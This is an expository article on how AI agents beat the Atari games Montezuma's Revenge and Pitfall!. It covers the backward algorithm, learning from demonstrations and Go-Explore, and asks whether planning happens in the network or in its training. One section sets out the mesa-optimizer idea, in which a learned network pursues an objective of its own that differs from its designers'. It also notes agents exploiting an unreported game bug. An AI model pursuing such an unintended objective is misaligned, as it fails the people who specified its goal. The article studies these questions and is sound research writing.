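# Where the planning happens when AI agents solve hard-exploration games: in the agent or in its training

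## What it means to place planning in the agent or in its training

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are platform games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Artificial intelligence researchers treat them as the standard examples of a hard-exploration problem, a task in which random actions almost never reach a reward because reaching one takes a long, exact sequence of actions. Learning programs failed at both games for years, until several quite different systems beat them. A system that fetches a key and carries it past skulls and pits to a distant door appears to plan ahead. Some planning probably did take place, but it may have happened in the program that plays or in the process that produced that program. The difference matters for a hypothesis in AI safety that training can produce neural networks that run their own searches in pursuit of their own objectives.

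### The two games

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player steers an explorer through the 24 rooms of an Aztec pyramid, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding enemies and traps. The score stays at zero until he picks up the first key, which lies in the room where the game begins. To reach it, he goes down a ladder, across to a pole, onto a raised platform, down a second ladder, left, jumping over an enemy, and up another ladder (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

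In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI used probability to explain the difficulty. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each leg of the route. If a random player had a one-in-ten chance of completing each of five legs, it would complete all five in a row one time in 100,000. The true figure is worse, since uniformly random actions produce a reward about once every half a million steps. Even if each step lasted only one frame, at 60 frames per second, that is more than two hours of continuous play for a single key.

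The amount of exploration needed also grows exponentially with the length of the route. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, in which one of two buttons moves the agent a step forward, the other drops it off the cliff, and the only reward is at the end. A random player needs on the order of 2^N steps to cross a cliff of N positions. That is about a thousand steps for ten positions, a million for twenty, and a billion for thirty.

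Rare rewards are a particular problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever actions preceded a reward, so without rewards it has nothing to strengthen. The deep Q-network (DQN) was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of the Atari games, yet it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of training, or about 38 days of play. When Machado, Bellemare and colleagues reran DQN for *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), it occasionally stumbled on a reward but never learned to get one consistently.

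Pitfall! is harder still. Its hero searches 255 screens of jungle for 32 treasures. Rolling logs and holes cost him points, and a beginner meets those long before any treasure. Machado and colleagues point out that random play is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simple agents learn to stay put. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe agents that either stand completely still or shuffle back and forth near the start. They call such a reward deceptive because it steers the agent the wrong way. By their count, standard reinforcement learning algorithms had run for up to 22 billion frames without scoring above 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge or above zero on Pitfall!, excluding runs that used human demonstrations or were tested without randomness.

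### How researchers turn a game into a test

Nearly all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in 2012. It emulates the Atari 2600 console and presents each game as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives the screen image and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The reward at each time step is usually the change in the score. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to game over. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action, often by giving each possible action a probability.

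Training covers everything that runs before researchers freeze the final policy. This includes the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and any stored game states, practice schedules or bonus rewards that help it. In deployment, the agent plays for its score using the network and any other machinery that still runs beside it. Published Atari scores do not always separate the two stages. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging scores from the last episodes of training, with no separate test, because they want agents to perform well while they learn. Such an average measures the network and its training apparatus together.

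The emulator is a restorable simulator, meaning that a program can save the exact state of the game at any moment and return to it later with a single command. This matters a great deal for the question of where planning happens. A human player who dies in the tenth room has to start again in the first, but a program can reload the moment before the mistake and try something else any number of times. Researchers disagree about whether to allow this. Ecoffet and colleagues hold that randomness must be present when the agent is tested, but that training may exploit a simulator without randomness.

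The original emulator is also deterministic. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result, so an agent can score by replaying a memorized list of joystick movements without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to show how well this can work. It stores every history of play it has met in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

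Their remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25 percent chance at every time step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. After retraining under this rule, the Brute scored 308 points on the game Asterix, down from 6,909, and 148 on Space Invaders, down from 1,432. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders.

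### Where a search can run

Search, or planning, means generating candidate action sequences or strategies, comparing them by some objective, and keeping the better ones. This definition applies regardless of who or what generates and compares the candidates, or when.

Search can happen during training. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, keeps an archive of saved game states and explores outward from them before the network that will play the game exists. The learning algorithm also performs a more general kind of search, through possible weight settings for those that earn more reward. Both searches stop when training ends, and the network keeps only what they left in its weights, which may be no more than a good action for each situation.

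A search can also run while the agent plays, either beside the network or without one. The Arcade Learning Environment supports this directly. *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (2018) describes a loop in which the agent uses the simulator to look ahead from the current state, takes the first action of the best sequence it finds, and repeats the process from the new state.

Bellemare and colleagues tested two planning methods. Breadth-first search, which expands every option in turn, reached only about a third of a second ahead with 100,000 simulation steps per frame. Searching one full second ahead exhaustively would take 18^60 steps, or roughly 10^75. The other method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), runs more of its simulations on the branches that look promising. It took around 15 seconds to choose an action and scored 290,700 on Asterix, where their best learning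 agent scored 987. UCT works out each move afresh by simulation instead of relying on learned weights.

On Montezuma's Revenge, however, UCT scores 0. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to a state space too large to explore effectively, even for a planner that works inside the emulator. A perfect model of the game and a good general-purpose planner are not enough. The search also has to be directed towards promising places far from the start, and most planners that choose one move at a time never reach them.

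Finally, the network itself can run a search between receiving a screen image and choosing an action. It would represent possible continuations, evaluate them and select among them, all in its internal activations. Engineers have designed some networks to do this, such as TreeQN, which performs a tree search over its own internal representation of game states. The more interesting possibility is that ordinary training could produce such a procedure without anyone having written it.

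### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A learning algorithm meets this definition because it searches through weights, and in machine learning they call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also meets the definition, that network is a mesa-optimizer. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below instead of one level above.

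The two optimizers can have different objectives. The base objective is the one the programmers specify, such as the expected game score. The mesa-objective is the one the network's own search uses to rank its options. Nobody specifies it, and training finds one that works. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would earn the same training score. Among blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective could search competently for the wrong thing. A network without search can also fail in a new setting, but it has no objective of its own to pursue there.

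On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, and one could describe it as maximizing the amount of water that stays in, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed it, who searched through possible objects for one that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally does no optimizing itself when it labels a picture.

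A game-playing network could be like a bottle cap in this sense. It might collect the first key in Montezuma's Revenge on every attempt because a search during training found the route and stored it in the weights. Its behavior would look the same as that of a network that works out the route each time. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, since nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer and neural networks are difficult to interpret. Their main distinction, however, is between the work of the base optimizer and the work of the learned algorithm, and they count the hard-coded tree search in Go and chess programs as part of the learned algorithm's work. For the Atari systems, it helps to treat such a tree search separately from the weights, because an experimenter can switch it off and see what the weights do alone.

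### The inference, and how to test it

When a network masters a hard-exploration game, it shows that something searched for the winning actions, but not that the network itself plans. The argument that the network plans starts from the game's sparse rewards. The agent must complete a long sequence of correct actions before it receives any feedback, and random action will not produce such a sequence, so success requires planning. Bellemare and colleagues wrote in 2012 that games like Montezuma's Revenge "seem to require high-level planning" far beyond the methods they had. Training on these games rewards only agents that succeed, so it should favour networks that plan, and mastery would be good evidence that training has produced a planner. The weak step is from "success requires planning" to "the network plans", because the search could have been done by the final network, a program running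 next to it, or an apparatus that the researchers removed before the test.

Four questions help to close that gap for a particular system:

- What does the searching, and by what objective does it compare the candidates?
- When does the search run: before the policy is final, or during play?
- What is left of the performance if the experimenter removes the machinery at test time?
- What happens if the game changes?

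The UCT planner and the Brute both search by game score, but they differ in where the planning happens. UCT searches during play, through copies of the emulator, and cannot play without them. The Brute accumulates its search results over many episodes, so its best stored sequence still earns its points after the search stops, as long as the game repeats itself exactly. Sticky actions can make that sequence fail, because one unexpectedly repeated action can lead to a history that the Brute's tree does not contain.

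Small and large changes to a game test different things. Sticky actions separate a memorized list of movements from a policy that responds to the screen, but they don't show whether that policy plans. DQN handles them easily, though it has no built-in lookahead. A larger change, such as moving a door or a ladder, can help test for planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches at run time to adapt to a new situation immediately, and a policy of fixed habits to need further training. Later versions of the Arcade Learning Environment allow some tests of this kind by letting researchers switch between a game's modes and difficulty settings.

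Such a test can still mislead. A network that plans well may fail because it does not recognize the altered ladder, and one with many learned habits may pass without planning. Because the definition concerns internal structure, a behavioural test can only give evidence for or against a search inside the network. Showing that search directly requires examining the network's computation.

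## Agents started from human demonstrations

A person can help an agent with a hard-exploration problem by solving it first. In 2017 and 2018 several teams used human play of Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! to train networks, some of which scored far higher than any agent that had learned from scratch. In the blog post announcing their own agent, Salimans and Chen divided such games into exploration, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward, and learning, which means remembering that sequence and generalizing it to slightly different situations. A demonstration largely solves the exploration problem and leaves the network with the learning problem. The agents below differ in how they receive the demonstration, and in one of them part of it stays attached to the network during play.

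### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen's method, now usually called the backward algorithm, uses a recording of a single game. For every time step, the recording contains the emulator state, the player's action and the reward that followed. The method uses it mainly as a list of states from which to start the agent.

At first every practice episode begins near the end of the recording. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with the first key. The emulator puts the explorer right in front of the key, one jump from the reward, and a player pressing buttons at random soon makes that jump by accident. Once the agent makes it reliably, the starting point moves back to halfway up the ladder. Later it moves to the floor where the agent has to jump over the skull, then to the rope, and finally to the start of the game.

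In full, the training loop runs as follows:

1. A central program keeps a reset point, which is a time step in the recording, and sets it at the end.
2. Each of 1,024 copies of the game picks a start at random from a few time steps at or just before the reset point, restores the emulator to that state, and plays on with the current policy.
3. The central program counts the episodes in which the agent scored at least as many points as the human did from the same start.
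4. If at least 20 percent of the episodes pass, the reset point moves back a little. Otherwise it stays where it is.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights towards the actions that earned more, and the loop repeats until the reset point reaches the first moment of the game.

The 20 percent threshold is low. The agent can fail four attempts in five and still move on to a longer stretch.

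Training makes little use of the human's button presses. The network has a memory of recent screens, so before each episode the program replays a short piece of the recording to fill that memory. PPO then updates the weights using only the agent's own play. The reward is based on game points, with no bonus for playing like the human.

Ionel-Alexandru Hosu and Traian Rebedea had already reset Atari games to states from human play in 2016, but they did not move the start gradually backward, which Salimans and Chen found vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration. At about the same time as Salimans and Chen's work, *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) moved the start backward along one demonstration in large grid worlds and in the four-player game Pommerman, on a schedule fixed in advance for each task. Salimans and Chen also tried fixed schedules, but found that on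 Montezuma's Revenge the start had to move at a pace set by the agent's success.

### The cliff walk, started from the far end

The blind cliff walk, a game with two buttons and a single reward at the far end, illustrates how many steps the method saves. A random player starting from the usual place needs on the order of 2^20 steps, about a million, to cross 20 positions.

With a demonstration, the agent starts one step from the end. It has two buttons to choose from, and half its random presses earn the reward, so it learns the right one almost at once. The start then moves back one position. The agent already knows the rest of the way, so it has only one new button to find. There are 20 such stages, and each takes on the order of 20 steps because the agent has to walk to the end to find out whether it chose well, for a total on the order of 400 steps. For a cliff of 30 positions, the total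 rises to about 900, roughly double, while random play needs about a billion steps, 1,024 times as many as for 20 positions.

Salimans and Chen checked this by experiment, with 20 random seeds, and measured how many steps a standard learning algorithm needed before it solved the cliff with 95 percent probability. The steps grew with the square of the length when the agent started from demonstration states and exponentially when it started from the beginning. (Their earlier blog post gave the growth as linear. The number of stages does grow linearly, but so does the walk in each of them.)

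The human recording already contains every position on the cliff's one safe path, and whoever made it had to know that path. The agent still searches at each position, but only between two buttons, so this method doesn't provide an efficient way to search the whole cliff.

In their toy problem, Salimans and Chen assumed a table with a separate entry for each position and no generalization between entries. After training on a 20-position cliff, the table amounts to 20 button preferences, which get the agent across without comparing routes or predicting what lies ahead. Salimans and Chen describe their method as a form of dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem from its last step backward and reuses the solved remainder at every earlier step. In dynamic programming, the planning happens while the table is being filled in, and using the table afterwards only requires looking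 up entries.

### One recording of Montezuma's Revenge

For the real game, Salimans and Chen recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points. They were novices and used a tool that let them run the game backward and correct their mistakes. Expert players without such tools have reported scores more than ten times higher.

Training ran for two weeks on 128 GPUs and used about 50 billion frames, or roughly 26 years of play at 60 frames per second. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play, more than any earlier published result. Training took too much computation for Salimans and Chen to measure how consistent the method is, but they report in their blog post that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge never converged.

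The finished policy still matched the recording's score in most games when it was left idle for up to 30 steps at the start. Replacing one action in a hundred with a random one cut the average score to 8,400, and sticky actions cut it to about 10,000.

The idle starts and the way the agent trained rule out the simplest explanation, that the network had memorized a list of joystick movements. The agent ran at a different frame rate from the recording and chose its actions with some randomness, so it could almost never reproduce the recorded states exactly. It had to respond to screens that were similar but not identical to those in the recording. The other two results show that this ability was narrow, since a few wrong movements could put the agent in positions from which it rarely recovered. Salimans and Chen note, from informal trials, that such disturbances also hurt human players' performance,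 though less.

The method did much worse on Pitfall! and on Gravitar, a space game. Salimans and Chen found no training settings that got the agent through the whole recording of either game, and they report no scores. One possible reason is that the agent can't see the games well enough. Salimans and Chen found both games hard to play themselves on the shrunken screen that the agent receives, and larger networks helped somewhat. Another possible reason is that the amount of randomness in the agent's play is hard to get right, because too much causes too many mistakes to match the human's score from an early start, while too little stops the agent from trying alternatives and learning.

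Researchers still use and adjust the backward schedule. *DiscoDemo* (2026) describes robot training that uses 20 demonstrations at once and moves the start on each one back only after nine of the last ten episodes from that point have succeeded. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the start move forward again after failures. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), which is about a card game, the starts come from the learner's own past games, including lost ones, so a later start is not always easier.

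### Agents that imitate instead

Resetting requires a simulator that can jump to any stored state. Other teams did not use resets and trained the network more directly on the human's play.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had a person play each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. Their agent, DQfD, extends the deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward Q(s, a) that each action a will bring in state s and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Before DQfD plays at all, it makes 750,000 updates on the recorded games. Part of what those updates minimize is an imitation loss:

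max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, human's action)

Here l(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the network's value estimate for the human's action is at least 0.8 higher than its estimate for any other. The remaining terms in the loss make the estimates agree with the rewards that followed, so that reinforcement learning can take over once the agent starts to play.

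From then on the agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that holds both its own games and the human's. New experience overwrites the agent's old games but never the human ones. On Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent drew on the human games more and more as training went on, which Hester and colleagues link to the agent reaching new screens.

DQfD still did poorly on Pitfall! and could not follow the human's route, even though the route was in its training data. The human's five games scored between 3,662 and 47,821 points, while DQfD averaged 57.3 over its best three million steps. (Elsewhere in the paper, Hester and colleagues report 50.8 and 394.0 for what appears to be the same kind of average.) A network that only copied the human's actions, without reinforcement learning, averaged 182.8.

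*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) scaled this approach up as Ape-X DQfD, which collects experience from 128 copies of the game and draws a quarter of every training batch from human play. On Pitfall!, it scored 3,996.7, and a version with a larger network scored 3,997.5. An average human scores 6,464, and the best of the five demonstrations scored 47,821. On Montezuma's Revenge, Ape-X DQfD scored 29,384, compared with 34,900 for the best demonstration.

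Pohlen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a longer "effective planning horizon". Their training discounts a reward by a factor of 0.999 for every step of delay, where earlier agents used 0.99, so rewards still count when they are about 1,000 steps away instead of about 100. This horizon is how far back training carries the credit for a reward. The network does not look 1,000 steps ahead when it picks an action.

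They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, testing on six games that included Montezuma's Revenge but not Pitfall!. Removing the human games severely reduced performance on the sparse-reward games, but removing only the imitation loss, which trains the agent to copy the human's choices, hardly changed it. So the human play helped mainly by putting rewarded sequences into the training data, so the algorithm could learn from them without having to find them first.

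Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, had only videos with varying colours, resolutions and on-screen text, without the human's actions or the emulator states. They first trained a network to predict the time between two video frames, or between a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack. Such a network tends to represent the player's position and the contents of the inventory, and not the look of the video. They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames in a single video and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen came close enough to one of the next two checkpoints.

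This agent averaged 76,812.5 points on Pitfall! and 58,175.1 on Montezuma's Revenge. Another version, trained with only the checkpoint reward and no game score, still averaged 54,912.4 and 37,232.7. Following a person's route closely was enough to beat the average human at both games.

| Agent | What the human supplied | Pitfall! | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD (Hester and colleagues) | Recorded games, copied and replayed | 57.3 | 4,638.4 |
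| Ape-X DQfD (Pohlen and colleagues) | Recorded games, mainly replayed | 3,996.7 | 29,384.0 |
| YouTube agent, checkpoint reward only (Aytar and colleagues) | One video to follow | 54,912.4 | 37,232.7 |
| YouTube agent, checkpoints and game score | One video to follow | 76,812.5 | 58,175.1 |
| Backward algorithm (Salimans and Chen) | Start states from one recording | No score; training failed | 74,500 |

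The scores are only roughly comparable. DQfD's are averages taken during training, while those of Ape-X DQfD and the YouTube agent are averages over 200 test games. All three agents' games began with idle steps, a disturbance that barely affected Salimans and Chen's agent, so the scores are weak evidence of how these three agents would cope with sticky actions.

### Who did the planning

In Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge run, the human did most of the planning, in the usual sense of the word, by deciding which rooms to visit and which keys to fetch. A tool for rewinding the game made this a full search, because the player could try a jump, see how it ended, and go back to try another, much as a program does with a restorable emulator.

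The schedule of start points then set the order of learning. It did not compare routes and only checked whether the agent did well enough to move on. PPO also searched, by trying variations in play and shifting the weights towards those that scored more, but it only had to work on a short unfamiliar stretch at a time. The network learned a suitable response to each situation on or near the route. All of this happened before testing. The network then scored 74,500 from the opening screen without the recording, the resets or PPO, something a UCT planner could not do without its emulator.

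The YouTube agent is harder to classify. Aytar and colleagues give its network two extra numbers at every step, measuring how close the current screen is to each of the next two checkpoints. The network presumably still needs these numbers when it plays after training. If so, the deployed system stores the human's route as a list of checkpoints outside the weights, and the agent is closer to following a given route than to having learned it.

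This shows that training never required these networks to plan, though they may still do some planning of their own. Whenever the backward algorithm added a new stretch, the agent could already play most of the rest, so it only had to learn how to reach a situation it could handle. The same is true when the recording doesn't come from a human, as when Go-Explore later used the algorithm on routes that a program had found.

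### Play that went beyond the demonstration

The agent did better than the human demonstration it learned from. Salimans and Chen report that it followed their recording for much of the game but collected more diamonds. It also used a feature of the game that they had not known about, which is that a key the player has already taken reappears if enough time passes. The agent picked up the key again and continued by a different path from theirs. This looks like the work of a system that weighs its options and finds a better plan, rather than one that merely absorbed a human's.

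Trial and error during training can explain the diamonds. During training, 1,024 copies of the agent play at once, each choosing its actions with some randomness. When a practice episode starts near a diamond that the human left behind, some copies will wander into it without needing to foresee the reward. Their scores go up, and PPO makes the movements that led there more likely. The habit then lasts unless the detour ruins the rest of the game and lowers the final score. The pass mark also encourages the habit, because an agent with an extra diamond can lose points elsewhere and still match the human.

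The agent could have found the returning key through a longer accident of the same kind. Some copies happen to be in the right room after the key has returned, touch it, and go on to score more than the copies that missed it. Salimans and Chen do not describe how their agent found the key, so this explanation is sufficient but unconfirmed. One reason to favour it is that the recording did not show that keys return, so the agent could not plan around that fact until it had run into it by playing. PPO could then turn the discovery into a habit without any search during play.

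*Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with an extra term that favours the actions of experts. For Montezuma's Revenge, it used 14 recorded expert games that covered only the first of the game's worlds. A typical trained policy beat the best recording in 16 percent of its games. In some test games, policies exploited an unreported bug that no expert had shown them and scored as much as 804,900 points. The reported averages exclude those games.

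The small size of the improvement also fits local trial and error. Salimans and Chen's agent gained 3,000 points over its recording, about 4 percent, while expert humans have scored above 700,000. An agent that could plan across the whole pyramid would have had many more points to find. The fall to 10,000 points under sticky actions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A system that worked out its route afresh from each screen should often be able to recover from a delayed step, but in this game a delayed step can be fatal at once, and the agent had no practice with sticky actions. Altering the rooms is a better way to look for planning inside a network, but Salimans and Chen disturbed only the agent's movements.

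## Go-Explore with saved game states

The backward algorithm needs a recording made by someone who already knows the route. Go-Explore makes that recording automatically by searching the game with saved emulator states and random joystick movements. It stores the best routes it finds and only then trains a network on them. The Uber AI Labs team announced the method in November 2018 and published its mature version in *Nature* in 2021.

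### Detachment and derailment

Before Go-Explore, the usual answer to sparse rewards was an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the training process gives the agent for reaching novel states. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that the best agent without demonstrations averaged 11,347 points on Montezuma's Revenge and finished the first level in one run out of ten. On Pitfall!, methods of this kind scored nothing. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) suggests that two faults, called detachment and derailment, explain most of the trouble.

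Detachment means that an algorithm stops going back to a promising area before it has finished exploring it. In their 2019 preprint, Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts each game between two mazes. The agent happens to enter the western maze and learns to walk halfway through it, receiving a bonus for each new stretch. By chance, it then enters the eastern maze, where bonuses are plentiful, and explores it fully. Half of the western maze remains unexplored, but the agent has already collected the bonuses on the path leading there, so it has no incentive to return. The network has probably also lost the ability to walk that path, because training on the eastern maze has overwritten what it learned in the western one.

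Derailment happens when an agent has a reason to return to a distant place but its own exploration keeps it from getting there. Most learning algorithms explore by taking random actions throughout the game. Suppose a room lies 100 exact actions from the start and any mistake is fatal. An agent that makes a random mistake on 5 percent of its actions reaches the room about six times in a thousand attempts. At 1 percent, it reaches the room in 37 percent of attempts, but once there it tries something new only once in a hundred actions.

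Go-Explore addresses detachment by keeping a list, outside any neural network, of places it has reached. It addresses derailment by exploring only after it has returned to a place on the list.

### The exploration loop

The list is the archive. Each entry stands for a cell, which is a group of similar game states that Go-Explore treats as one place. The entry holds a saved emulator state, the actions that led to it and the score on arrival, and the program also counts visits to each cell. At first the archive contains only the opening state of the game. The program then repeats four steps:

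1. It picks a cell at random, with a probability proportional to the weight W = 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration rounds that have passed through that cell.
2. It restores the emulator to the cell's saved state.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, stopping early if the game ends. Each action has a 95 percent chance of simply repeating the one before.
4. It assigns every state it met to a cell. It adds any cell that is new. For a cell it already knows, it replaces the entry if the new route has a higher score, or the same score with fewer actions.

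A cell has a weight of 1/2 after three rounds have passed through it and 1/10 after 99. The weight never reaches zero, so the program can always return to any cell.

Repeating actions in step 3 keeps the explorer from jittering on the spot. Each action lasts four frames, so a full round is less than seven seconds of play, and a typical run of one repeated action lasts a little over a second. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried the search without repetition, and it still beat the best earlier agents in most of the games they tested.

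None of this uses a trained network. The program uses the screen only to identify cells, not to choose movements. It doesn't learn how to jump over a skull, so it has to get past each new one by chance.

### Four rounds on a small map

An invented map shows how the archive grows. From the Start, one path leads right to a Bridge and another leads left to a Ladder. The Ladder goes straight down to a Cellar, which the player can also reach from the Bridge by a long detour. A Key worth 100 points lies beyond the Cellar. The table follows one possible run.

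| Round | Cell restored | What the random actions do | Change to the archive | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Walk right to the Bridge, then fall off | Adds Bridge, 30 actions from the start | Start 0.71, Bridge 0.71 |
| 2 | Bridge | Take the long detour to the Cellar | Adds Cellar, 90 actions | Start 0.71, Bridge 0.58, Cellar 0.71 |
| 3 | Start | Go left to the Ladder and down to the Cellar | Adds Ladder, 20 actions; cuts the Cellar's route to 50 | Start 0.58, Bridge 0.58, Ladder 0.71, Cellar 0.58 |
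| 4 | Cellar | Reach the Key | Adds Key, 90 actions and 100 points | Start 0.58, Bridge 0.58, Ladder 0.71, Cellar 0.50, Key 0.71 |

A detached agent would have gone wrong in round 3. By then the search had moved off to the right, but the Start still had just over a third of the total weight, so a later round was likely to return to it and find the Ladder. Round 4 began from the state saved in round 3, so the route to the Key takes 50 + 40 = 90 actions. The program joined these actions from two separate rounds, which works because the emulator always gives the same result for the same actions.

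Even this crude form of Go-Explore needs far fewer attempts than random play. A random player with a one-in-ten chance of completing each leg needs about 100,000 attempts to complete five in a row. Go-Explore needs about ten tries per leg, so if only one round in five starts from the farthest cell, it needs about 250 rounds.

The weights don't depend on the score. During these four rounds, the program favoured places it had rarely visited and used the score only to choose between two routes to the same cell. At the end of the exploration phase, it returns the highest-scoring route it found.

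### Deciding what counts as one place

Cells must be coarse enough to group nearly identical frames, which would otherwise fill the archive, but fine enough for the program to tell when it has found something new.

In the 2018 version, the program shrank each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and grouped screens that produced the same image into one cell. With these cells, the search visited 37 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average and solved the first level in 65 percent of runs. On Pitfall!, it visited 22 rooms and found no treasure. Lehman and colleagues suspected this was because many Pitfall! rooms look identical on screen.

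The 2021 version adjusts the image size and the number of brightness levels automatically for each game. Every 40 million frames, the program tries 3,000 rounds of random settings on a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and gives each setting the score

O = H / L, where L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells that the setting produces, and T is the target number, one cell for every eight frames in the sample. H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells, from 0 to 1. For a sample of 10,000 frames, T is 1,250. A setting that spreads the frames evenly over 1,250 cells scores 1, while one that spreads them evenly over 5,000 has L = 2 and scores one half. With these automatic settings, the search collects treasure in Pitfall!. With a fixed setting tuned for Montezuma's Revenge, it collects none, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to too few cells.

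This adjustment is itself a search over ways of dividing up the game. It uses about a quarter of the exploration phase's computation and finishes before the network's training begins.

In a second variant, people supply some knowledge of the game. A cell is then a combination of the room and the player's position, plus the level and the keys held in Montezuma's Revenge, and small hand-written programs read all this from the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers also wrote a special weight:

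W_total = 0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

Here, L is the highest level reached so far, l is the cell's own level, and h is the number of horizontal neighbours the cell has in the archive. The bonus k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 otherwise. A cell one level behind L therefore gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have, and a cell two levels behind gets a hundredth. This weight reflects a person's idea of progress through the pyramid, though it doesn't contain the route. It mostly affects speed, because the search still reaches the end of the third level with the ordinary weight W and the same cells.

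### A planner that finishes before play begins

Ecoffet and colleagues compare this phase with classical planning. A classical planner keeps a frontier, a list of states it has reached but not yet looked beyond. It picks a state from the frontier by some rule, expands it by trying the actions available there, and adds the resulting states to the frontier. In Go-Explore, the archive acts as the frontier and a round of random actions acts as the expansion. The weight W also resembles the exploration bonus in the UCT planner.

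Go-Explore differs from a classical planner, which can try every action from a state and then cross that state off. Go-Explore only samples from the possible continuations, so it has no way to determine that it has exhausted a cell and never removes one. Ecoffet and colleagues see their method as a way to apply planning principles to games with too many states for an exhaustive search, where they say no known planning method works. On Montezuma's Revenge, 2BFS, a classical planner from 2015, did better than UCT but scored only 540.

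When the search happens matters more for the question of where planning happens. UCT searches again before every move, while Go-Explore searches the whole game once and keeps a fixed list of joystick actions. The Brute also produces a fixed list. Go-Explore and the Brute are both open-loop searches, so their resulting actions do not depend on what appears on the screen.

Despite this similarity, the Brute scored only 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. Its tree branches by history, so two ways of reaching the same ledge become separate entries, while Go-Explore merges them into one cell and keeps the better route. The Brute also follows the best-scoring history so far, which gives it no guidance while every history scores zero. Go-Explore's weights favor rarely visited places, which guides exploration even before it scores any points.

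The exploration phase found routes that outscored the average human in all 55 Atari games of a standard collection and the best learning agents in 85.5 percent of them. The routes are lists of actions for an emulator without randomness, so their scores are not evidence of how well any network plays.

### Robustification

Go-Explore's second phase, robustification, trains a network to reproduce or beat the best routes under random disturbance. It uses the backward algorithm, with starting points that move gradually from the end of a recording towards its beginning. Ecoffet and colleagues made several changes to it:

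- Ten recordings replace Salimans and Chen's one. The exploration phase can produce them cheaply by running several times, and the program picks one at random for each practice game. An earlier trial with a single recording had been somewhat unreliable.
- Some practice games start from the real opening of the game, even before the backward schedule gets that far, because the agent can sometimes find rewards from there.
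- Sticky actions are switched on during the agent's own play.
- Rewards are divided by a scale calculated from the recordings. The usual practice on Atari is to clip rewards to a narrow range, which makes small ones count for too much.
- A further loss term trains the network to imitate successful play. In the two Atari games where the researchers removed this term, the final scores did not change significantly.
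- The schedule moves on when the agent succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, where Salimans and Chen required 20 percent.

Each exploration run used two billion frames before the researchers extracted recordings from it, and robustification used ten billion on most games. With ten recordings, one from each of ten runs, the total is 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of play. Because this took so much compute, Ecoffet and colleagues trained networks for only 11 games, chosen because they are hard to explore or because earlier agents played them worse than people.

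### The scores

The table shows Ecoffet and colleagues' results for five of the 11 games in the variant without game-specific knowledge. The exploration column shows the best score from each search, averaged over 50 searches. The network column shows averages over 1,000 test games with sticky actions for each of five training runs.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier agent under sticky actions | Exploration phase | Final network |
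|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
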